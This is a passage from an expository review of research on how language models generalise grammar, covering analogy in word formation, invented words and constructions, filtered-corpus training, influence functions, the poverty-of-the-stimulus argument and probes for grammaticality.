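| Analogy, types | 62.2 | 61.0 | 76 | 64 |
| Analogy, tokens | 68.8 | 70.3 | 70 | 52 |
| GPT-J | – | – | 63.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 44 | 40 |

The token-based analogy model matched GPT-J best on both endings. This left open whether GPT-J uses analogy for the variable endings and a rule for the regular ones. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns. They measured how much more probability GPT-J gave to the noun that occurs than to the one that doesn't. They argued that if GPT-J used a rule, the noun's frequency in the Pile shouldn't affect this difference. But the difference was larger for nouns with over 100 occurrences than for nouns with ten or fewer, for all ten endings tested and with every prompt. The effect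 of frequency was smallest for the most regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms all these nouns by analogy.

People seem to generalise differently from GPT-J, whose choices depend on how often each word following a pattern occurs. The type-based analogy model predicted people's choices best, which suggests that speakers consider how many different words follow the pattern and give little weight to how often each one occurs. A comparison of people and GPT-J on 2,835 rare English words showed the same difference. People find a word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts, whereas GPT-J gave words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than other words.

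GPT-4's choices matched people's even less often than GPT-J's did, but this comparison is shaky. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so the researchers prompted it to choose a noun instead. With only 50 adjectives per ending, its agreement rates of 40 and 44 per cent are also compatible with no relation to people's choices.

### What a defender of rules can answer

The table doesn't favour analogy as clearly as the conclusion suggests. Among the type-based models, the rule model matched GPT-J better than the analogy model on both endings. The analogy model did better only among the token-based models, which count occurrences, and even there its lead over the rule model on -ive was not statistically significant. It beat the best rule model by 2.6 points on -ive and 4.6 on -ous, or about one and two adjectives out of 50, and its predictions still differed from GPT-J's on roughly three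 adjectives in ten. A rule learner based on a different theory of rules might do better than the one tested.

The result for -ive and -ous is also fully compatible with the view that learners acquire rules. English has no firm rule for these endings, so a learner has little choice but to go by similar words. The result doesn't show how a learner handles subject-verb agreement, where there is a rule to learn.

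That leaves the frequency effect as the only evidence against a rule for regular endings such as -ish. The effect counts against the theory that speakers never store a regular form once they have the rule, but a model could have both the rule and a memory of the word. Suppose the rule alone makes "selfishness" 50 times as probable as "selfishity", and frequent exposure to "selfishness" multiplies that ratio by ten. The model would then be more confident about "selfishness" than about a rare noun formed the same way, even though the rule alone would have produced "selfishness".

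Spelling may have affected the close cases. Adding -ness keeps the adjective intact ("cormasiveness"), while adding -ity changes its spelling ("cormasivity") and may split the word into different tokens. A model that tends to repeat tokens from the prompt would favour -ness for this reason alone. The tendency can't be very strong, since GPT-J usually chose -ity after -able.

Hofmann and colleagues have good evidence that the frequency of particular similar words influences GPT-J where English usage varies. Their stronger claim, that GPT-J handles no ending by rule, depends on an assumption about rules that someone who thinks the model uses them doesn't have to accept.

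### An irregular pattern extended in the wrong direction

As an earlier section described, the small networks in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* depended heavily on how common a verb pattern was. The study also tested them on invented verbs. In Spanish, *poner* ("to put") has the stem *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the subjunctive (*ponga*, *pongas*), but *pon-* in the other present-tense forms, such as *pones*. Neither sound nor meaning explains why the "I" form shares a stem with the subjunctive, so a learner has to pick up the grouping from the verbs themselves.

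The networks learned to produce a third form of a verb from two given forms. On real verbs that were not in their training set, four of the five networks grouped the forms correctly even when only 10 per cent of the training verbs followed the pattern, although one of the four separated the two groups less clearly. The researchers then tested the networks on 15 invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. The speakers had used the expected stem in 37 per cent of their "I" forms and 27 to 29 per cent of their subjunctive forms. The three networks with the clearest grouping used it in 0 to 4 per cent of "I" forms and 79 to 88 per cent of subjunctive forms. They had apparently extended a simpler pattern, with one stem for the subjunctive and another for everything else. The other two networks used the expected stem about half the time in every form.

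All five networks scored above the human average of 33 per cent, so a comparison of overall accuracy would not have shown the difference. But the researchers acknowledge a flaw in the test, which is that the invented verbs alternate between consonants that don't alternate in Spanish, as in *bus-* and *but-*. A network may have learned the grouping of forms but failed because the alternation was unfamiliar.

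### New words in sentence patterns

Some sentence patterns have a meaning of their own, which linguists call constructional meaning. "He hammered the metal flat" means that the hammering made the metal flat, although no single word expresses this. Speakers understand the pattern with verbs they have rarely or never heard in it, as in "I brushed my hair smooth".

*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) used such sentences to test whether models understand the pattern when it contains real words that rarely appear in it. Each of 435 items paired a sentence with a statement, such as "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", and models had to decide whether the statement follows from the sentence or contradicts it. A second set of 99 items used sentences with the same form but a different meaning, such as "I bought the apples fresh", where the buying didn't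 make the apples fresh. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models were given no worked examples.

| | Common meaning | Same form, other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1 | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 74 | 52 |

The models seem to apply the more common meaning even where the words exclude it. Scivetti and colleagues attribute this to the first set of patterns being much more firmly established. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the models date from 2024, and the human figures are less reliable than they look because they measure how far another of the study's authors, rather than ordinary speakers, agreed with the original labels. Some statements are also stronger than the sentences they go with. For example, GPT-4o denied that apples bought fresh were "completely fresh" beforehand, and a careful reader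 might at least hesitate over "completely".

Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, used invented words to test two processes that affect how far speakers extend a pattern. In coercion, the pattern changes how people interpret a word that doesn't fit it. In "I drank the bottle", for example, "bottle" means its contents. Preemption, by contrast, stops speakers from using a form that would otherwise make sense. A child who keeps hearing "went" where "goed" would be expected infers that people don't say "goed".

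In the coercion test, four sentences introduced an invented noun as a container or a substance. In one text, someone corks a "glempkit" and lifts it by the rim, and the last sentence is "Then he sipped the glempkit." The alternative text introduces "tropmir" as a substance and ends "Then he chipped the tropmir." Two native speakers found the container text more natural in 94 per cent of 60 pairs, because English speakers readily name a container when they mean its contents. Qwen3-32B agreed in 85 per cent of pairs, GPT-5.4 in 75 and a base version of Llama 3.1 in 65. The other models scored between 49 and 60 per cent, consistent with guessing.

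So some models coerce, and others show no sign of it. Even the high scores call for some caution, because the two texts differ in their verbs as well as in the direction of coercion, and a model could prefer "sipped" to "chipped" for reasons unrelated to containers.

To test preemption, Bonial and colleagues used a group of English adjectives that begin with "a-", such as "asleep" and "afraid". People say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. In a 2011 experiment, Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found that people partly extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people and four of the models put the adjective before the noun.

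| | Like "asleep" | Like "sleeping" | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 85 | 42.5 | 50 |

All four models avoided the familiar "a-" adjectives before a noun, but none clearly avoided the invented ones. With 40 items per group, GPT-5.4's ten-point preference in the wrong direction could be chance. It is still far from the 26-point preference that people showed in the right direction. (People produced sentences freely while the models chose between two, so only the differences within a row are comparable.)

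When asked directly, the models sorted the invented adjectives almost perfectly. They could identify "asneld" as having the same shape as "asleep", but they still didn't apply the restriction on that class of adjectives.

The models avoid "the asleep cat" but fail to extend the restriction from known words to a new one. Bonial and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next token gives no direct signal about what speakers avoid. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models, like speakers, could only have learned to avoid "the asleep cat" from how rarely it occurs.

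A restriction related to meaning carried over to invented verbs somewhat better. English allows "Sarah sold her sister the document", but "Sarah dragged her sister the document" is barely acceptable. When earlier sentences made an invented verb's meaning clear, GPT-4o-mini chose this word order in 35 per cent of cases for verbs of giving and 12.5 per cent for verbs of dragging or carrying. GPT-5.4's figures were 32.5 and 20 per cent. Most other models made little or no distinction between the two kinds of verb.

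### Working out a rule from examples

An invented system can have new rules as well as new words. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, a Brown University study that the *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted for its February 2026 issue, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models a task from research on how people form concepts. The learner sees a few objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, and says which are "wudsy". It is then told the right answers and moves on to the next set, for 25 sets in total. The learner has to work out the meaning of "wudsy" from the examples.

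Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only "and", "or" and "not" (for example, "blue or small"). The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object". The table shows the percentage accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

| | "And", "or", "not" | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
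| Gemma-7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| GPT-2 (14 sets only) | 70.3 | 70.9 |

GPT-4 and Gemma did at least as well as people on the simpler rules. Their scores on the harder rules are less impressive than they seem, because GPT-2 got 70.9 per cent on those rules with fewer examples, even though it showed little sign of learning the simpler ones. A learner can probably reach about 70 per cent just by tracking how often the answer is "true" and which features go with it.

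High accuracy doesn't show that a model has found the rule, so Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new set. For the simpler rules, its labels followed the stated rule in 96.3 per cent of cases. But by the end, its stated rule was equivalent to the real one for only 44.1 per cent of these simpler rules, while a program that searches through combinations of logical operators found 82.4 per cent. For the rules about the whole set, GPT-4 never stated an equivalent rule, while the program found 22.7 per cent.

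GPT-4's rules were often long lists of features. For "blue or green" it proposed "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle", which fits 95 per cent of the objects it had seen and is wrong only for blue circles. This looks like a summary of past examples that happens to be nearly right. People may do the same, but there is no comparable data because participants in the original experiment described their rules too vaguely. Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models fit human behaviour at least as well as the logical program does.

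They take the 96.3 per cent as evidence that the stated rule and the labels have a common source in the model. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 may just have followed the rule it had written, which was already in its context when it produced the labels. Overall accuracy on the simpler rules also fell from 98.7 to 93.4 per cent when GPT-4 had to state a rule, so it apparently produced the labels in a somewhat different way when it wasn't asked for one.

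### Following a rule from its description

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages in ordinary English and asked models to use them without any examples. The title refers to the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. If that is true, they should fail when the correct answer goes against those patterns and no example shows what it looks like. The study ran five set-ups 50 times per task: GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without reasoning before the answer.

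One task used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for a normal English story. In another, it asked for a story in a new language built from the same pairs. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57 per cent in the second. The figures for OLMo were 0.6 and 71 per cent. Listing the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the models use them. Only Llama showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

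In another task, models had to pair each verb with a second, irrelevant verb with the ending -qw. When the prompt added that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task, the first system marks the past with -qw, the present with -jx and the future with -kz. The second marks the past with -jx, the present with -kz and the future with -qw, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. There were about 15 such requirements, covering vocabulary, word order and family relationships. All the models came closer to the answer than random strings did, but a model could do that by copying parts of the prompt. The untranslated sentence would have been a better baseline.

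A second translation task largely avoids this problem, because the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning also produced some exact translations, which are much better evidence than the average scores.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for their test material. Only one of 19 characteristic strings from the prompts and answers occurred, at most four times per collection and in unrelated contexts. They also checked which token would most often come next in these collections after each of 12 versions of the translation prompts, and it belonged to the correct answer for only one version. The collections include OLMo's training text, but nobody outside the companies can search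 GPT-4o's and Qwen's. Even so, a model is very unlikely to have memorised translations between languages made up for the study.

Models did worst on roughly the tasks whose answers split into the most tokens, although the researchers have so far checked this on only one sample answer per task. A low score may therefore partly reflect trouble writing unusual strings rather than a failure to understand the rule.

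A model can complete "two wugs" from stored examples, because English text is full of plurals in -s. No stored examples show how to turn -qw into -jx, so a correct translation has to depend on the rule in the description, and it provides evidence of generalisation that completing "two wugs" cannot. The models may have met many other puzzles about invented languages, but those would have taught them how to use a description, not what this one requires.

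However, a model that can apply a written rule doesn't necessarily use rules to produce ordinary English. Someone can use a grammar book to put a Latin noun into the right case without having learned Latin. Tests with invented adjectives by Bonial and colleagues suggest that a model can also have one ability without the other, since GPT-5.4 could say which words belong with "asleep" but still usually preferred phrases like "the asneld cat" when it had to choose.

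## Removing the evidence from the training data

An invented word is new to a model, but it usually appears in a familiar kind of sentence. Even if "wug" never occurred in the training text, many plurals did, so the model can treat it like a familiar noun. To remove those examples as well, researchers delete a whole construction from the training text and train a new model on the rest.

### How filtered training works

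When a prepositional phrase stands between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb still agrees with the subject. A filtered-training experiment on this construction has five steps:

1. Write a filter, which is a program that recognises the construction, usually from an automatic grammatical analysis of each sentence.
2. Delete every training sentence that the filter picks out.
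3. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining text.
4. Test it on minimal pairs that contain the construction.
5. Compare its score with that of a similar model trained on the full text.

The deleted sentences are direct evidence because they contain the construction itself. Related sentences in the remaining text are indirect evidence, since a learner could infer the construction from them. For example, "The lights don't appear" shows that verbs agree with their subjects, and "He bought a sketch of lights" shows that a phrase like "of lights" can follow a noun.

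If a model trained on the filtered text still prefers the right verb, it can't be recalling the test sentence or adapting a stored sentence with the same structure. Using a new test sentence rules out only recall, since the training text may contain thousands of sentences with that structure.

Even after filtering, a model could still rely on a surface pattern. It could learn "agree with the first noun" from short sentences such as "The lights don't appear", and this pattern also gives the right verb for the sketch of lights.

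Each construction needs its own training run, which takes a lot of compute, so researchers use small models. The filter can also miss some examples of the construction, leaving the model with direct evidence, or delete too many sentences, in which case the model may do badly because it lacks other information it needed.

### Fifteen constructions missing from Wikipedia

Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and six colleagues introduced this method, Filtered Corpus Training, in 2024. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also has a chapter on it. The team trained transformers and recurrent networks on about 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia and tested them on BLiMP's minimal pairs. Twelve of the 15 filters select sentences for removal by grammatical analysis, and the other three by particular words. The rarest construction filtered out ("It's herself who Karen criticized")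 occurs in fewer than one sentence in 10,000. The most common, a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, occurs in about 18 per cent.

Removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy only slightly for both types of network. *Finding Structure in Language Models* concludes that the models generalise beyond their training data, because they correctly judge types of sentence they have never seen.

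This conclusion is too strong for some of the 15 constructions. Three filters delete a construction only when it contains words from BLiMP's vocabulary. The filter for determiner-noun agreement leaves "those products" in the text because "products" isn't on its list. These filters test whether a model can extend a familiar construction to other words.

A small drop in accuracy also means little if the model had not learned the construction from the full text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, retested the published transformers trained on the full text. On three constructions, these models scored 33, 47 and 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so they had little or no accuracy above chance to lose. For the other nine constructions, the small drop is good evidence that the models did not depend on stored examples, if the filters worked.

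### "A beautiful five days"

Patil and his colleagues did not identify the evidence their models used instead. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) looked for such evidence for a rare construction. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days" as well as the more common "five beautiful days", even though "a" doesn't usually go with a plural noun. They trained small transformers on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has taken in by early adolescence. The construction occurred in 2,448 sentences, or 0.02 per cent of the text.

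To pass an item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Models trained on the full text passed about 70 per cent of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47 per cent. Misra and Mahowald give 6.25 per cent as chance, which assumes the four comparisons are independent. But a model that scored the five phrases at random would rank the correct one first 20 per cent of the time. The models trained without the construction did much better than either figure, while models that counted sequences of two or four words passed no items.

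Misra and Mahowald also checked whether examples that their filter had missed could explain the result. They assumed that it had missed as many as 300. In the unfiltered training text, they changed 300 of the 2,448 examples to a wrong word order, such as "a five beautiful days". If 300 examples were enough to teach a word order, models trained on this text should have done better on the wrong order and worse on the real one, but their scores hardly changed.

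Another version of the text put every example in an order like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on it passed 37 per cent of the items in that order and about 43 per cent in the real order, which they had never seen. Something in the rest of English must therefore favour the real order.

The researchers also deleted related constructions to find out which ones the models had learned from. Models trained without phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural measure as a single thing, gave the test phrases clearly lower scores. Deleting a large random part of the text had less effect. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look the most closely related to the test phrases.

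A surface pattern also helped. In the training text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do, which by itself favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". When the researchers evened out the two frequencies, the transformers' scores fell, and so did those of a model that only counted four-word sequences. Removing "a few days" and related phrases barely changed the counting model's scores, so the transformers must have learned something from these phrases that short word sequences don't capture.

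Examples of the construction itself still helped a great deal, as the drop from 70 to 47 per cent shows. They helped more when they contained many different adjectives and nouns, much as varied subjects helped Hobbs and McCoy's networks learn agreement.

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, studied an even rarer construction, as in "I couldn't lift the red box, let alone the blue box". It occurs fewer than 300 times in a similar text of 100 million words. Models trained on this text recognised that "let alone" needs a negation in 98.6 per cent of items. Models trained without the construction and relatives such as "much less" and "never mind" were still sensitive to its form, but most of this sensitivity disappeared when the researchers removed the words "let" and "alone" from the text altogether. Phrases such as "let me go" and "leave him alone" seem unlikely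 to teach a model that "let alone" needs a negation, so the test may partly measure what the two words usually occur with.

The models did not learn what the construction means, even when trained on the full text. For example, if someone can't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black ones, the black ones must cost more. The models got 4.9 per cent of such items right, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. An item counted as right only if the model answered correctly with the colours in both orders, so a model with a fixed preference for one colour would score near zero.

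### Which sentences teach a construction

Misra and Mahowald could only test the related constructions they had thought of. Dai and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence changed a particular prediction. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each sentence in turn, which nobody can do for millions of sentences.

An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation. Each training sentence pulls the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in a certain direction. One can also work out in which direction the parameters would have to move for the model to do better on the test pairs. If the two directions agree, the sentence helped. In symbols, the estimated rise in the model's error on the test pairs if one sentence were missing is

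influence ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g

where *g* is the pull of the training sentence, *q* describes how the error depends on each parameter, and *N* is the number of training sentences. *H* describes how firmly the whole training text holds the parameters in place, because a pull matters more where they move easily. For a large network *H* is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

Dai and colleagues trained five transformers on the Wikipedia text and scored every sentence's influence for each of the 15 constructions. They set aside the sentences that Patil's filters flag as direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the text. Then they trained new models without these sentences and tested them on pairs not used in the scoring. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The table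 gives results for six of the constructions, in per cent.

| | Direct evidence in the text | Accuracy, full text | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear. | 18.3 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| There aren't many / all lights darkening. | 1.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores. | 0.5 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
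| Only / Even Bill would ever complain. | 0.1 | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself. | 0.01 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 33.6 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen. | under 0.01 | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the influential sentences had a larger effect than removing random ones for all 15 constructions and all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences that shared many words with the test pairs usually had little effect, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

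Many of the influential sentences share some structure with the construction. For the sentence about the actresses, one was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Its reflexive also has to match the subject rather than a nearer noun, but the nearer noun is in a prepositional phrase instead of a relative clause. Influential sentences had a median of 4.7 times as much of the relevant structure as random ones, by a measure based on the filters' conditions. Grammatically related constructions shared about twice as many influential sentences as unrelated ones (11.7 against 5.8 per cent).

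### What this does to the earlier conclusion

These results support the view that models learn constructions partly from related sentences. But some of the accuracies are too low to be explained by missing knowledge alone. A model that has learned nothing about a construction should score about 50 per cent, and one that scores 6 per cent prefers the wrong sentence almost every time. The method removes sentences that push the model towards the right answer and leaves those that push it the other way, so it can reverse a weak preference that was never a rule. Dai and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy mostly where the models trained on the full text were weakest, and they accept that for such constructions the removal may only shift preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates.

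They also report that direct evidence makes up a median of only 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and at most 34.1 per cent. They take this to mean that direct evidence plays a modest part in learning. But a rare construction doesn't occur often enough to make up much of the 60,000. Questions with words like "ever" make up about 0.01 per cent of the text, or a few hundred sentences, so their share of the 60,000 could not have reached 1 per cent. It was 0.4 per cent, which means that a large share of these questions must have been among the 60,000. Among the 100 most influential sentences, direct evidence is the majority for four constructions, and its share is 90 per cent for the pattern "there are many".

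The 5.7 per cent covers only the direct evidence that the filters caught. Nobody has measured how much they missed. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, but say the amount is probably small because Patil and his colleagues preferred filters that delete too much. Any sentences the filters missed would also have been in the training data for Patil's models. The influence scores come from models that were trained on the direct evidence, so they don't show which sentences matter to a model trained without direct evidence of the construction.

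Influence functions are only partly reliable. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss, which is rarely true of a neural network. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Under the Influence* by training models with and without a given construction or fact. They found that high-scoring sentences are relevant on average but don't always contain that construction or fact. The retraining by Dai and colleagues partly answers this worry by showing that the selected sentences matter as a group, even if individual scores are unreliable.

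Sindlinger and colleagues also ask whether short word sequences left in filtered texts might be enough to keep accuracy modestly above chance. They point to *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), which added invented nouns to the training text. Models learned which reflexive goes with a new noun from sentences like the test sentence, but not from related ones such as "[noun] helping the child loves herself". That task differs because the model must learn a fact about one word from a few sentences, while a model trained on filtered text has the rest of English to learn a construction from. The result still suggests that models learn from indirect evidence only when there is plenty of it.

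### The poverty of the stimulus

Filtered training also bears on Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children who hear "Is the boy smiling?" could conclude that questions are formed by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Only sentences such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" distinguish the two rules, and children rarely hear them. Since children still learn the second rule, which is correct, Chomsky argued that they must be born with something specific to language that guides them.

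If a network without such equipment learned the rule from the same input, the argument would lose a premise. But Warstadt (2023) pointed out that a model's success doesn't show it could learn the rule without the deciding sentences if its training text contains some of them.

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words, mostly speech, which is about as much as children hear by the age of five. They deleted questions with a relative clause on the subject (0.22 per cent of sentences) and sentences with reflexives that have several possible antecedents (0.067 per cent). For the other two phenomena, islands and "wanna", there was no direct evidence to delete. They trained the comparison models on the same amount of text with the deleted sentences put back. The table shows accuracy in per cent,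 with a 5-gram model in the last column.

| | Filtered, 10 million words | Unfiltered, 10 million | Filtered, 50 million | Unfiltered, 50 million | 5-gram, filtered, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the man who the boy did see leave? / Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| The boy said the girl likes herself / himself. | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
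| What did the girl see that / whether he likes? | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| When / Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

In samples of 1,000 suspicious sentences for each phenomenon, Yang and colleagues found that the filter had missed no questions and six reflexives, such as "People like her don't often get themselves murdered". They estimate that about 30 such reflexives remained in 1.5 million sentences, while the filter would delete roughly 1,000 from a text of that size.

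They conclude that transformers can extract structural regularities from indirect evidence alone. The models trained on filtered text scored above chance on all four phenomena, and removing the deciding sentences made little difference to the scores. For questions, though, this is weak support, because the 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformer and can't represent the structure. The transformers also did not improve with more text. The scores for "wanna" varied so much between training runs that the apparent benefit of filtering may be due to chance.

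Reflexives give the best evidence of structural learning, since the 5-gram model did worse than chance on them, but the transformer's gain came from one type of sentence. At 50 million words it scored 80 per cent on items like the one in the table, but only 50 per cent on items like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". In both examples, matching the reflexive to the nearest noun would give the right answer.

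In experiments, children's accuracy on reflexives rises from about 58 per cent at age four to 89 per cent at six, while the transformers reached only 73 per cent after training on 100 million words. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models a head start, for example by training them first on nested brackets or by guiding their attention with grammatical trees. This improved their scores on general grammar tests but not consistently on these four phenomena. The experiment weakens the claim that the input is useless without inborn grammar, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the models did not learn what children learn.

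### Adding evidence to a trained model

Training an existing model a little further on altered text takes much less computation than training a new one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, did this to study statistical preemption, which models had failed to extend to invented adjectives like "asneld". On this theory, hearing "donated the books to the library", for example, should put people off saying "donated the library the books". According to a rival theory, entrenchment, hearing a verb often in any pattern makes people reluctant to use it in new ones.

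The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 further on sentences with ten such verbs and measured how much more surprising the unusual form was than the usual one. The gap started at about 0.9 bits per word. Tripling the usual form widened it by 0.73 bits, making the two forms equally common narrowed it by 0.43, and tripling the unusual form narrowed it by 0.29. Other verbs hardly changed.

The model's preference therefore responds to how often each verb's two forms occur. Guo and colleagues see the usual form's stronger effect as a sign of preemption, but they acknowledge that GPT-2 had already been trained on more of the usual forms, so the extra sentences may only have reinforced an existing preference. The experiment also can't show how GPT-2 acquired its preferences. They regard training from scratch on controlled text as the stronger test of that.

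### From small models to large ones

Nobody outside the companies can filter the training text of a commercial model, and retraining such a large model repeatedly would cost too much. Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 hours on high-end chips to train 275 models of 67 million parameters each. Sindlinger and colleagues have filtered the most text, up to 5.6 billion tokens, but commercial models train on far more.

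If a small model learns a construction without direct evidence, then networks of this general type can do so, probably including larger ones. But a large model was also trained on the direct evidence, often many thousands of examples, so the small model's success doesn't show whether the large one relies on memorised examples or generalises from indirect evidence. The large model has more capacity to memorise and also more indirect evidence to generalise from.

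Failures carry over less well to models trained on much more text. GPT-4.1 got 94 per cent of the "let alone" items right in a version of the test that asked it directly, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on all nine sentence types that Yang and colleagues tested. These scores can't settle the argument about children, because such models have read far more than a child hears, probably including linguists' discussions of these constructions.

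Two findings that Dai and colleagues cite suggest different answers about whether results from small models apply to large ones. Alaa Khaddaj and two colleagues found in 2025 that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways. Roger Grosse and his colleagues found in 2023 that the texts that influence larger models share fewer words with the prompt, so larger models may draw on more distant evidence. If a large model's training text is public, researchers can at least count how often a construction occurs in it, but they can't tell from the count whether the model would have learned the construction without those examples.

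## Looking for the rule inside the model

Two different mechanisms can give the same answer to every sentence in a test, however many sentences it contains. For example, the agreement rule and "agree with the first noun" give the same answers on many tests. Better test items can rule out some patterns, but there may always be another that nobody thought to exclude. Researchers therefore also study what happens inside the model between the input and the answer.

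A transformer computes a list of numbers for every token in a sentence and revises the list in each of its layers. These lists are its internal states. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the subject is plural, from an internal state. In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state and runs the rest of the model to see whether the output changes.

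Only an intervention can show that the model uses the property, because a state can contain information that has little effect on the output. In Wei and colleagues' study, for example, BERT sometimes chose the more common verb form even though its states contained the verb's number.

### A direction for grammaticality

To train the probe that sorted unpaired sentences, Wang and colleagues used 50,000 ordinary sentences and a damaged copy of each, with no examples written by linguists. They damaged the copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens, as in "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away". The probe also detected the subtler errors in BLiMP. It was worse than the model's probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as expected of a measure of grammar alone.

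In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Jane Li and Najoung Kim (2026) used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's last-layer state at the full stop or question mark that ends a sentence. Then they averaged the states of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and subtracted:

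θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The result, θ, is a direction that points from the ungrammatical sentences to the grammatical ones. To classify a new sentence whose state is *x*, the probe multiplies each number in *x* by the corresponding number in θ and adds up the products. If this total, θ·x, is above zero, the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, which averaged (0.3, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−0.3, −1) for ungrammatical ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives θ = (0.6, 2). A new sentence at (−1, 0.5) scores (0.6 × −1) + (2 × 0.5) = 0.4, which is above zero, so it counts as grammatical. Real states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Because this classifier only compares two averages, it is less likely than a more flexible one to piece the distinction together from scattered clues.

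Li and Kim first computed θ from example sentences in linguists' publications and tested it on BLiMP's 67 datasets. A dataset counted as a success if the probe beat probes computed from shuffled labels reliably and by at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13 per cent of datasets for the smallest model and 94 per cent for Qwen3-14B. This is a low bar, and in the five models with the strongest signal, successful English probes were right about 67 per cent of the time on average, where guessing gives 50.

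The signal appeared at the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical and was absent at the word before it, so the probe was reacting to the error. Li and Kim then tested whether θ might really stand for something that usually accompanies grammaticality:

| What the probe might track instead | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of the sentence | Compute θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones | Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model |
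| Plausibility | Classify sentences that all make no sense | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average and at most 4.3 |
| Other properties, such as truth or vividness | Use the grammar probes to detect these properties | Success in 11 per cent of cases, against 56 per cent between grammar datasets |
| Anything θ shares with these properties | Subtract the shared part from θ | Almost no change |

The subtraction in the last row works as follows. If φ is the direction for another property, such as plausibility, the corrected direction is

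θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ) / (φ·φ)] φ

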